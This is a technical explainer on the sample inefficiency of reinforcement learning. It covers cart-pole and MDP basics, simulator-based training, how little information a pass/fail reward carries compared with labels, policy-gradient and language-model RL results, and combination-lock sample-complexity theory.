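# Why reinforcement learning needs so many samples, and what happens when it is trained in simulators instead

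## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and simulators

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow its own actions. Engineers use it when nobody can list the right moves in advance but the outcome is easy to score, as in winning a game, keeping a robot upright or hedging a financial option at low cost. In supervised learning, which is more common, a program learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. RL usually needs far more data than supervised learning. When real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, practitioners train the program in a simulator, and the simulator's errors affect the behavior it learns.

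A small textbook problem can introduce the terms. A pole is attached to a cart by a hinge with no motor, and a controller keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. The rules here come from Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, part of a software library of RL test problems. The controller receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then chooses one of two pushes of fixed force. Each attempt starts with the pole nearly vertical and ends when the pole leans more than 12°, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or the controller has made 500 decisions. The controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, according to the constants in OCaml's *package fehu*, which reimplements the same problem, so a full attempt lasts ten seconds.

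### Learning from an expert's record

Suppose first that an expert can already balance the pole. A recorder stores the four numbers and the expert's push at every time step, 50 times a second. Ten full attempts give 5,000 labeled examples, and a learning program fits a function that predicts the push from the four numbers.

This is supervised learning as Barto and Dietterich describe it in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. The training data are pairs (x, y), with the inputs x drawn from a fixed probability distribution D(x). The program searches for a function h that minimizes the expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)). On the cart, x is the four numbers, y is the expert's push, and the loss L is 0 when the prediction matches the expert's push and 1 when it does not.

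Copying an expert in this way is called behavioral cloning. One known weakness is that the record covers only the states the expert visits. A good expert never lets the pole reach 10°, so the record has no examples of what to do there. If the fitted function pushes the wrong way at 3°, the pole can move to angles outside the record, where the next push is little better than a guess. A function that agrees with the expert on 99% of recorded states would still err about five times in 500 decisions. Barto and Dietterich make the same argument about a car on a highway, where even 99.99% accuracy on the states a good driver visits can end in a crash, because a single mistake may put the car in a state that good drivers never reach.

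### Learning from reward

Without the expert, the program has to find out by trial which pushes on the cart keep earning points. It gets one point for every time step until the attempt ends, or 50 points for each second of balancing.

Researchers describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), the collection (S, A, P, R, γ), and a rule for where each attempt starts.

| Symbol | Name | On the cart |
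|---|---|---|
| s, in the set S | State: the facts that matter for what happens next | Position, velocity, angle, angular velocity |
| a, in the set A | Action: what the learner can do | Push left or push right |
| P(s′ ∣ s, a) | Transition probability: the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s | The laws of motion over 0.02 seconds |
| R(s, a, s′) | Reward: the score for that one step | 1 point |
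| γ, from 0 to 1 | Discount: the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward | A choice of the designer, such as 0.99 |
| π(s) | Policy: the rule that maps what the learner observes to an action | "Push toward the side the pole leans to" |

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The state therefore has to include velocities. A pole at 2° that is swinging back to vertical needs a different action from one at 2° that is falling, and the angle alone does not distinguish them.

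One complete run from start to end is an episode. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in an episode, here at most 500. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average in a given environment:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H ]

Here rₜ is the reward after decision t, and E is the average over random starting positions and any other chance events. With γ = 1, the value is the average number of time steps the pole stays up. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite even in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ). This number also serves as an effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or two seconds of balancing, and discounting changes the learner's objective. A policy that always drops the pole after 100 steps has a discounted value of about 63, against 99 for one that lasts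 all 500, whereas the undiscounted values are 100 and 500.

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A program with accurate Q values for the best policy can solve the problem by always picking the push with the larger Q. All these quantities depend on both the policy and the environment, so the same policy may balance the pole on one cart for 500 steps and drop it on another after 80.

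### Where the two kinds of learning part

Barto and Dietterich point out that a designer can turn any supervised task into an RL task by giving larger rewards for smaller losses, though there is seldom a reason to do so because it makes the problem harder. They find no general way to do the reverse, because the learner can't tell from the reward or the next state which action was correct.

A reward scores only the action the learner took. If the learner pushes right and earns a point, it doesn't find out what pushing left would have earned, whereas an expert's record of a push to the right also shows that left was wrong. The cart's reward is especially uninformative because Gymnasium awards a point even on the step that ends the episode, so the push that finally drops the pole scores the same as the pushes that held it up. The learner has to try both actions and compare what follows, so it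 must use some of its experience on the worse one.

The data also depend on the current policy. The 5,000 recorded examples stay the same as the program learns from them, whereas an RL program starts by collecting episodes of falling poles and sees more nearly upright poles as it improves. The lecture slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning* notes that a small local change in the policy can greatly change the return, meaning the total reward. If the push is reversed in a narrow band of angles around 1°, nearly every episode will pass through that band and go differently afterwards. Old data therefore become less relevant. Some widely used methods, called on-policy, learn only from episodes produced by the current policy and discard them after each update. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a paper on fast robot training, describes such methods as inherently sample-inefficient for this reason.

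Finally, an action's effect may appear much later. A pole that passes 12° may already have been impossible to save for half a second, which would put the decisive mistake 25 decisions earlier. MIT's course notes *Reinforcement learning* (2022) show how slowly a learner can connect a reward to earlier actions. In their example, a robot can step left for a reward of 1, or walk right along a ten-step hallway for a reward of 1,000. The robot uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q values and corrects each entry using the entry for the next state. The first trip down the hallway raises the value of only the last position before the reward. The second trip raises the value of the position before that, and the increase reaches the starting point on the tenth trip. Until then, stepping left looks like the better choice at the starting point.

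### What a simulator provides

A simulator is a program that produces the next state and reward for any action. Barto and Dietterich use the older term "generative model" and explain that such a program in principle contains the same information as P and R, but is often much easier to write than a list of every transition probability. A cart-pole simulator takes the four numbers and a push, and uses the equations of motion to calculate the four numbers 0.02 seconds later. Apart from the rules for ending an episode, it needs only a few constants. OCaml's package sets gravity to 9.8, the masses of the cart and pole to 1.0 and 0.1, half the pole's length to 0.5 and the force of a push to 10.

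Simulating cart-pole takes little arithmetic, so experience is quick to generate, and a graphics processor (GPU) can run many copies in parallel. *Optimizing Data Collection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the speed of cart-pole simulation kept rising up to 2¹⁹ copies, about 524,000. Brax, a general physics simulator that must also detect collisions, stopped getting faster at 2¹², about 4,100. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues present an open-source framework for training robots in simulation. On their version of cart-pole, a single GPU ran about 719,000 time steps a second, including the time spent learning. At 0.02 seconds a step, that would be about four hours of balancing for every second of computing.

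A simulator is also easy to reset. On a laboratory bench, a person or an extra mechanism has to stand the pole up again after each fall. A simulated episode can start anywhere, for example with the pole at 11° and falling, so the program can practice recovering from positions it would rarely reach by itself. *FlashRFCL* uses this freedom by starting episodes near the goal and then working backward to harder starting points. Some simulators, however, can only run forward from a fixed start. The amount of data a learner needs depends on its kind of access to the environment, so Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes several cases separately. These include one where the learner can use simulated experience to choose among policies, and another where it has no simulator and must follow a single unbroken chain of experience.

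The remaining advantage of simulators is safety, because a simulated crash breaks nothing. This also affects how researchers evaluate algorithms. The MIT notes mostly evaluate an algorithm by how many interactions it needs to find a nearly optimal policy, ignoring the rewards it collects on the way, and describe this as reasonable when learning takes place somewhere safe or in simulation. A trading desk that learns with its own money, however, has to count the losses it makes while learning.

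### Real samples, simulated samples and computing time

Calling a method "efficient" can mean that it needs few real samples, few simulated samples or little computing time. Real samples are time steps or episodes on the actual system, and collecting them takes staff hours, uses up equipment or puts money at risk. Simulated samples require only computation. Computing time is how long the hardware runs, both to simulate and to update the policy.

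These measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Zakka and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. They ran PPO for 60 million time steps on most tasks and SAC for 5 million. The table below gives computing times based on their measured speeds on cart-pole. Its last row shows how long the same number of steps would take on a physical cart making 50 decisions a second.

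| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps in a run | 60 million | 5 million |
| Time steps per second on one GPU | 719,000 | 30,900 |
| Computing time | 83 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Same steps on a physical cart | 14 days | 28 hours |

The researchers chose the run lengths, so these do not measure how soon each method succeeded. Even so, the arithmetic shows why someone might choose PPO if they had a fast simulator but would not if they had only a physical cart.

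*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) directly compares PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks, with similar results. TD-MPC2 is model-based, meaning it fits a model of the system and plans with it. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer time steps to perform well, but PPO, running 2,048 copies of the simulator at once, often did so in less real time. The other two methods ran in their standard form with one copy each, and Hamed and colleagues leave open how parallel versions would compare. They call SAC "sample efficient", but the samples it saved were simulated and therefore easy to produce. The saving would matter far more to someone who planned to train on hardware.

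*FlashSAC* (2026) divides computing time into time spent on the simulator, which is the same for every learning method, and time spent on the method's own calculations. The second part can be much larger. When Zakka and colleagues trained a cart-pole policy from camera images, simulation, rendering and choosing actions together took 9% of the training time, and most of the rest went into updating the neural networks, so a faster simulator would hardly have helped. Model-based methods also spend time fitting a model and planning with it. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MR.Q, which does no planning, reached high scores in fewer hours than a model-based method, although both had the same budget of 10 million time steps. Hours matter even when computation is cheap, because engineers seldom write the right reward at the first attempt.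 They train a policy, see it behave oddly, rewrite the reward and train again.

A simulated sample is still not equivalent to a real one. Gymnasium's cart runs on a frictionless track, but every physical track has friction. Another 60 million simulated steps may bring the policy closer to the best one for a frictionless cart, but it will learn nothing about friction from them. Zakka and colleagues also trained policies in their simulator, with randomized conditions meant to prepare them for real hardware, and then moved them to physical robots with no further training. A policy for a robot arm lifted a small block in all 12 real trials. A policy for a robot hand, which had to keep turning a cube to new positions, managed three turns or fewer before failing in half of its ten real trials. When a policy has learned mostly from simulated samples, it remains unclear which of its abilities can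 be trusted on the real system and how many real samples it takes to find out.

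## Why a reward carries less information than a correct answer

Information theory provides a way to measure the difference between seeing the correct answer and seeing only a score for the answer tried. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. If a learner assigns probability p to an event and the event then happens, the learner gains −log₂ p bits. This gain is zero if the learner was certain of the event, and it grows the less likely the learner thought the event was.

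### Counting the bits

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an untrained model has to choose the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Only one token is correct, and the model gives each the same probability, p = 0.00001. In supervised learning, the model is given the correct token, which provides −log₂(0.00001) ≈ 16.6 bits of information.

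In RL the model guesses a token and earns 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct guess also supplies 16.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100,000 tries. A wrong guess rules out one candidate and leaves 99,999, which is worth about 0.000014 bits. The average over both outcomes is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The reward for one guess here carries 0.00018 bits, so one labeled example carries as much information as the rewards for about 92,000 guesses. The gap is smaller when there are fewer possible answers.

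| Equally likely answers | p | Bits from a label | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

A reward can't carry more information than a label, because anyone who sees the correct answer can work out whether a guess would have passed. The formulas seem to show the opposite when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9, −log₂ p gives 0.15 bits for the label and H(p) gives 0.47 for the reward. But −log₂ p covers only the case where the favored answer is correct, while H(p) averages over success and failure. With two answers at 0.9 and 0.1, the label also averages 0.47 bits. If ten other answers share the remaining 0.1 equally, the label averages 0.80 bits, and the reward for guessing the favorite still averages 0.47.

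### When there are only two possible answers

When there are only two possible answers, a learner told that its guess was wrong knows which answer was right, so supervised learning and reinforcement learning give it the same information. With three or more, learning that a guess was wrong still leaves at least two candidates. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, compared learners that see the correct label after each prediction with learners that see only "right" or "wrong". With k labels, the best learner of the second kind makes at most on the order of k times as many mistakes as the best learner of the first kind, and for some problems the gap is that large.

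The disadvantage of right-or-wrong feedback can also be much smaller. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that learners choosing from a finite list of candidate rules can, in some cases, do nearly as well in the long run with this feedback as with labels. One wrong guess can rule out every rule that would have given the same answer, so feedback on one input also helps with others.

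Although the cart-pole controller chooses between only two pushes, its reward still carries less information than a correct answer because it does not grade each push. A pass or fail at the end of a 500-push episode supplies at most one bit about which of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences work. An expert's record of the same episode could supply up to 500 bits.

### The same shortage in the policy gradient

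Most RL on language models uses policy gradients, which adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. Let z be one complete attempt, π(z) the probability that the current policy produces it, and r(z) its reward, 1 or 0. The pass rate is p = Σ π(z) r(z), summed over all possible attempts. Because ∇π(z) = π(z) ∇log π(z), its gradient is an average over the policy's own attempts:

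∇p = Σ π(z) r(z) ∇log π(z)

No program can sum over every attempt, so it makes N attempts and averages those. This is the REINFORCE estimator:

ĝ = (1/N) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(zᵢ)

Each ∇log π(zᵢ) is the change in the weights that makes attempt i more likely. The reward multiplies it, so a failed attempt contributes zero. In the 100,000-token example with N = 1,000, about 99 batches in 100 contain no success and leave the weights unchanged. The remaining batch usually contains one success and produces an update 100 times the average. In a long episode this update is also noisy, because it makes every choice in the successful attempt more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the success.

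The supervised gradient for the same token is ∇log p, which equals ∇p/p. When p = 0.00001, this gradient is 100,000 times the average REINFORCE gradient, and the learner gets it from every labeled example.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories. One network trained on the correct categories. Another, trained with REINFORCE, guessed a category and received a reward of 1 if it was right. The network with labels improved steadily, while the REINFORCE network started with a low pass rate and made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of guesses per photograph.

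The researchers then made one change to REINFORCE. They divided the sum by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, which gives rare successes more weight. With enough guesses per photograph, the new method closely followed the network trained on labels, although it still received only right-or-wrong feedback. Part of REINFORCE's slowness therefore comes from how it weights its successes. But the change can't help when every attempt fails, and at p = 0.00001 a learner needs about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of at least one success.

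Practical methods also subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward, so that a failure makes the policy less likely to repeat what it tried. Without a baseline, REINFORCE makes no update after a wrong guess, even when there are only two answers and the wrong guess reveals the right one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt passes, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

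### Getting more out of each episode

A pass/fail reward is most informative on tasks the learner completes about half the time, because binary entropy is highest at p = 0.5. A curriculum keeps the learner near that point by starting with easy tasks and making them harder as it improves. Starting robot episodes near the goal, as FlashRFCL does, has this effect. In self-play, a program competes against a copy of itself, so the opponent improves at the same rate, each side wins about half the games, and every result carries close to one bit of information.

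Intermediate rewards give the learner feedback on steps that are more likely to succeed than the whole task. Suppose a task has five stages and the learner has a one-in-ten chance at each, so it completes all five once in 100,000 episodes on average. A reward given only at the end supplies 0.00018 bits per episode. A reward for the first stage supplies 0.47 bits from the start, and once the learner has mastered that stage, the reward for the next one becomes just as informative. However, the learner may find a way to collect intermediate rewards without finishing the task.

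A value function helps by estimating, partway through an episode, how the episode will end. If the estimate for the cart falls from 400 remaining steps to 20 after a single push, that push was probably the mistake, and the learner can correct it without changing the rest. Using the estimate as a baseline instead of a plain average also reduces the variance of the gradient. A value function learned from the same rewards adds no outside information, but it lets the learner use more of the information in them.

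### The argument that RL on language models is inefficient

Companies first pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens of text. The model predicts each next token, and the actual next token serves as the label. In RL, the pretrained model writes a long chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and the model receives a reward. Each token is a time step, and each finished answer is an episode.

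The philosopher Toby Ord compares pretraining with RL in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a token of text supplies at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits for most of the run, when the model can already predict much of the text. Reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, so a pass/fail reward supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest software tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per episode. He estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

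The shortage of information also depends on how long a model spends at each pass rate. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computing, a model that starts at one in 100,000 uses four-fifths of the computing needed to reach 100% while it is still below one in ten, where a reward supplies less than half a bit. That premise is uncertain, because known scaling laws describe how prediction error falls with computing. If each tenfold fall in the failure rate takes the same amount of computing instead, far more of the training happens at high pass rates. Rewards carry little information there too, since a model that passes 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits per episode.

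Discussions of this subject often use the phrase "O(1) bits per episode", meaning a fixed number that does not grow with the episode's length. It comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which the researcher John Schulman wrote with colleagues at that AI company in September 2025. A policy-gradient update is the product G = S × A. S is ∇log π(z), and A is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline. The learner can calculate S without seeing any reward, so everything new about the unknown reward function R has to enter through A:

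I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B

The left side is the information that the update carries about R, given what the learner already knew, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit, regardless of the length of the episode or the size of the network.

Schulman and colleagues used this bound to predict that RL would need to change very little in a network. They tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small added matrices. The model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. The smallest version of LoRA had about 3 million adjustable numbers, compared with 8 billion in the full model, and it worked as well as training the whole network. The result fits the bound but doesn't measure how much information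 the model learned.

Thinking Machines also says the claim may hold only for policy gradients, because a model-based method learns from every observation as well as from the reward. The bound is a maximum, and a policy that never succeeds gets zero bits from its rewards.

### What controlled tests have found

The simplest test comes from a blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*. A small network had to memorize one number between 1 and N, with ten repeats of each setting. When given the correct number as a label, it needed two episodes at every N. When given only a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

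The growth is close to proportional, as the theory predicts. The post attributes it to a limit of one bit per episode, but a guess at one number in 100 supplies only 0.08 bits. At one bit per episode, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify the number. The network also failed to use some of the information it received, since a program that crossed off each wrong guess would need only about 50 tries on average. A reward based on distance from the target did worse. It took 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and did not succeed within 10,000 for the larger ranges. The author thinks the network settled on guesses that earned partial credit. A version with language models succeeded in only 3 of 120 runs, too few to draw any conclusion about them.

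Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* is a better test on language models. The researchers trained a model on mathematics with RL, then used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher scored every token by the probability it would have given that token. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, where RL had taken 70, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. Some of that reduction came from shorter answers and smaller batches.

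Feedback on every token therefore helped a great deal, but much less than you would expect from counting bits. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, yet the copy needed only seven to ten times fewer steps. The comparison also leaves out the work of producing the teacher, which existed only because RL had already found a good way to solve the problems. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a single reward per answer for models that can discover better behavior, and a teacher's token-by-token scores for passing that behavior on to smaller models.

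### A few bits aimed at the task

The information argument does not easily explain how quickly RL improves a pretrained model, often within tens to thousands of steps. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which by Thinking Machines' count supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was pretrained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which would supply about 30 trillion bits at 3 bits a token.

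A count of bits doesn't measure how relevant they are to the task. Two correct solutions to an algebra problem may differ in their letters, the order of their steps and their wording. A model that learns by predicting one of them has to learn those choices along with the algebra. In RL the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Over many episodes the effects of incidental choices cancel out, while the effects of choices that change the answer add up. So although RL supplies far fewer bits than pretraining, nearly all of them are relevant to the task, while most of the bits from pretraining are not. This would also explain why RL can greatly improve a narrow skill but can't teach a language from nothing, which takes far more bits than rewards supply.

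Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If RL needs only a few relevant bits, it should work even when training can change almost nothing in the network. They trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems, adjusting only a handful of numbers.

| Adjustable numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised training |
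|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Because 208 bits can't hold much mathematics, Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and learned a more successful style, such as writing longer solutions. The starting score also varied with the setup. In a separate comparison that took its baseline from earlier work, the same model started at 88.2% on these problems and training 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8%, though its average over six sets of problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. The results cover only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models.

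Supervised training on a model's own successful answers tends to do no better than RL, even though it uses every token. This is a weaker argument for the same view, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which answers passed. Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate is exactly the average of ∇log π(z) over successful attempts, so the two kinds of training are more similar than they look.

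Ord accepts that the bits differ in value and that his figures are only upper limits. His own explanation is that RL gives a model depth rather than breadth. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance, while RL improves it mainly on the tasks that earn rewards. This explanation is compatible with the reply, and it means that RL can be a poor way to learn many tasks even if it is an efficient way to learn one.

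### What the starting policy contributes

The model in the 13-parameter experiment could already solve 76% of the problems, so each reward supplied about 0.8 bits from the start. More generally, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers, is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this with models that had different starting probabilities of producing a target quotation. When models received one reward at the end of each answer, the starting probability strongly affected whether RL worked. Models that almost never produced the quotation, including an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned nothing.

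Researchers disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recounts that models trained with RL do better than the original models when both get a few attempts at each problem, but the originals often catch up when both get many. In those cases, the original models could evidently already produce the successful answers, and RL made them more frequent. The training objective also matters. When Tajwar and colleagues gave rare successes more weight, the trained models beat the originals even over many attempts in seven of eight comparisons.

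A high starting score does not guarantee further progress. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used 1,877 artificial tasks to diagnose failed training runs. On the harder tasks, 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO from the same start reached only 0.314. Fifteen steps is a short trial, but 60 steps of GRPO after the demonstrations added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of task, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, so GRPO had few differences between attempts to learn from.

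RL from scratch is therefore short of information, which RL from a capable starting policy need not be. A new robot or trading policy may have nothing comparable to pretraining on trillions of tokens, so it must learn even the basics from rewards. A few demonstrations can partly make up for this. Before an experiment on finding paths through mazes, Tajwar and colleagues briefly trained their network with supervised learning, just so that some of its first attempts would succeed.

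## Why sequences of decisions need more samples

A reward carries less information than a correct answer, even when there is only one decision. RL has a further disadvantage when decisions come in sequence, because a wrong early choice can make every later reward unreachable, and a right one may earn nothing unless the choices after it are also right. Theorists often study this problem with an imaginary combination lock.

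### A combination lock

Suppose a lock takes 20 decisions, each left or right. One sequence opens it and earns a reward of 1, and all the others earn 0. There are 2²⁰ sequences, so a learner that guesses at random needs about a million episodes on average. Never repeating a failed sequence halves that average. Ten more decisions would multiply either average by about a thousand.

A supervised learner needs only one demonstration to open the lock, because it can copy the 20 decisions in a successful episode, each of which is a labeled example.

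More frequent rewards help almost as much. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) defines a lock with two states, in which the correct action keeps the learner in the starting state and any other action sends it to a "sink" that it can't leave. Suppose each correct action in the starting state earns a point. When the points stop, the learner knows which action was wrong and, with only two to choose from, which was right. It makes at most one mistake per decision, so it opens the lock in at most 21 episodes, and in 11 on average. It doesn't need the points if it can see which state it is in, because arriving in the sink also identifies the mistake.

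### Exploration and credit assignment

Exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they lead to. It is the only difficulty in the original lock, because a learner that has opened the lock once can repeat the sequence. Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier decisions were responsible for a reward.

A different lock shows the problem of credit assignment on its own. Suppose every episode ends with a score from 0 to 20, the number of correct decisions. A random attempt scores about 10, so the learner finds rewards immediately, but it doesn't know which decisions were correct. It can find out by changing one decision at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls. After the first attempt and 19 such changes, it can work out the whole combination and open the lock in the 21st episode.

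Noise makes this slower. If chance also moves each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), a single comparison reveals little, so the learner has to average over many episodes. About 1,100 random episodes would give it a 97% chance of identifying the correct choice for all 20 decisions. For 40 decisions it would need about 1,400, whereas random search on the original lock would need about a trillion. Credit assignment can therefore take many episodes, but in this example the number grows far more slowly with the horizon than it does for blind exploration.

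The cart-pole problem needs little exploration, because even a poor policy earns points from the first time step and a slightly better one earns more. A robot that earns a reward only for a finished assembly faces a problem more like the original lock.

### How supervised learning reuses its examples

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy or predictor within a stated error of the best. In supervised learning it depends only weakly on how many rules the learner has to choose from. Let Π be a finite class of rules and |Π| their number. If the learner measures every rule's error rate on the same m labeled examples and picks the lowest, its choice is within ε of the best rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

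m ≥ 2 ln(2|Π|/δ) / ε²

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,500 examples for a million rules (2²⁰) and about 6,300 for a trillion (2⁴⁰). The number grows slowly because each labeled example can be used to test every rule in the class.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Li, 2025), treats this kind of supervised learning as RL with two actions, a horizon of one and a reward of 0 or 1. With a longer horizon, an episode tests only the policies that would have made the same choices throughout. A learner that tests each policy separately needs on the order of |Π|/ε² episodes, so testing a million policies takes about a million times as many episodes as testing one.

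### Trajectory trees

*Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) describes a way to test every policy on the same data, using a simulator that can start from any state. The simulator tries each action once from the starting state and records the next state and reward. It then does the same from each of those next states, building a tree H decisions deep. Any policy follows one path through the tree, and the rewards along that path are a fair trial of that policy. One tree therefore tests every policy once, just as one labeled example tests every rule once.

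The number of trees needed is of order (V_max/ε)² log(|Π|/δ), where V_max is the largest possible total reward. This again grows only with the logarithm of |Π|, but with two actions each tree takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls to the simulator. A tree for 20 decisions takes about 2.1 million. If the environment is random and V_max is 1, reaching the same error and confidence as in the supervised example again takes about 3,500 trees, or more than 7 billion simulated time steps. The original lock involves no chance, so one tree is enough, but building it means trying every sequence.

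Kearns and colleagues also analyzed a learner that can only run episodes from the start, choosing actions at random. An episode of H decisions has a 1 in 2ᴴ chance of matching a given policy at every decision, and the matching episodes serve as trials of that policy. The number of episodes needed therefore again grows exponentially with the horizon H.

Starting with one policy and improving it by small changes takes fewer simulated steps. The program then builds only the branches that the current policy visits, so each evaluation takes H simulated steps per tree. This is closer to what practical methods do, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy in the class. It would fail on the lock, because a policy with several wrong decisions scores zero and still scores zero after any small change.

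### When the exponential cost is unavoidable

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, describe an earlier result that no cleverer method can avoid this cost in general. "Agnostic" means that the learner seeks the best policy in its class without assuming anything about the environment. For some classes, any agnostic learner needs samples on the order of

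min(Aᴴ, |Π|, S × A) / ε²

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. The three terms correspond to trying every sequence of actions, trying every policy, and learning what every action does in every state. For each there is a known method that nearly achieves it, so the learner can choose whichever is cheapest.

On the 20-step lock, the first two terms are about a million. The third is only 80 (two states times two actions times 20 steps), which is why a learner that can see the sink solves the lock so quickly. A learner needs exponentially many samples when there are so many states that it almost never sees the same one twice. One example is a lock that shows a new picture after every decision, where nothing in the picture reveals whether the learner is still on track.

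Starting episodes partway through solves the original lock. A learner that could start just before the last decision would find the right final action in at most two tries, then move back one step and repeat. But Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, proves that this approach can fail, even when the learner can start from a well-spread mixture of states at any step and its policy class contains the best policy. Li builds a lock with a second lock after it, so that episodes started partway through give a distinguishable reward only if all the remaining decisions are right. Working backward then gives no sign of progress, and the number of episodes needed is still exponential in H.

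The same paper shows how errors can multiply when a learner works backward from the last decision. The learner compares earlier actions using the policy it has already learned for later decisions, so mistakes in that policy distort the comparison. Suppose that, in the worst case, each step back doubles the inherited error and adds one unit. After 20 steps the total is about a million units. If the learner instead handles four decisions at a time, there are only five blocks and the total is 31 units, but it has to search 16 action sequences in each block. When the starting states cover the possible results of every single action well, balancing the error against the amount of search reduces the exponent in the number of samples from a multiple of H to a multiple of √H. To make the number of samples grow only as a power of H, known methods also assume "policy completeness", which roughly means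 that improving any policy in the class gives another policy in the class.

### Problems with few enough states to list

With a modest number of states, a learner can reuse data across policies that choose different actions. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) explains this by comparison with trajectory trees. A tree simulates every branch separately, even when many branches reach the same state. If the program instead stores one sampled result for each state, action and time step, every branch that reaches that state at that time step can use it. For the 20-step lock, this reduces the number of samples from 2.1 million to 80.

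The standard method samples every pair of a state and an action N times, counts how often each next state follows, and computes the best policy for a model with those frequencies. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the best from every starting state once the total number of simulated time steps is of order

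S × A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

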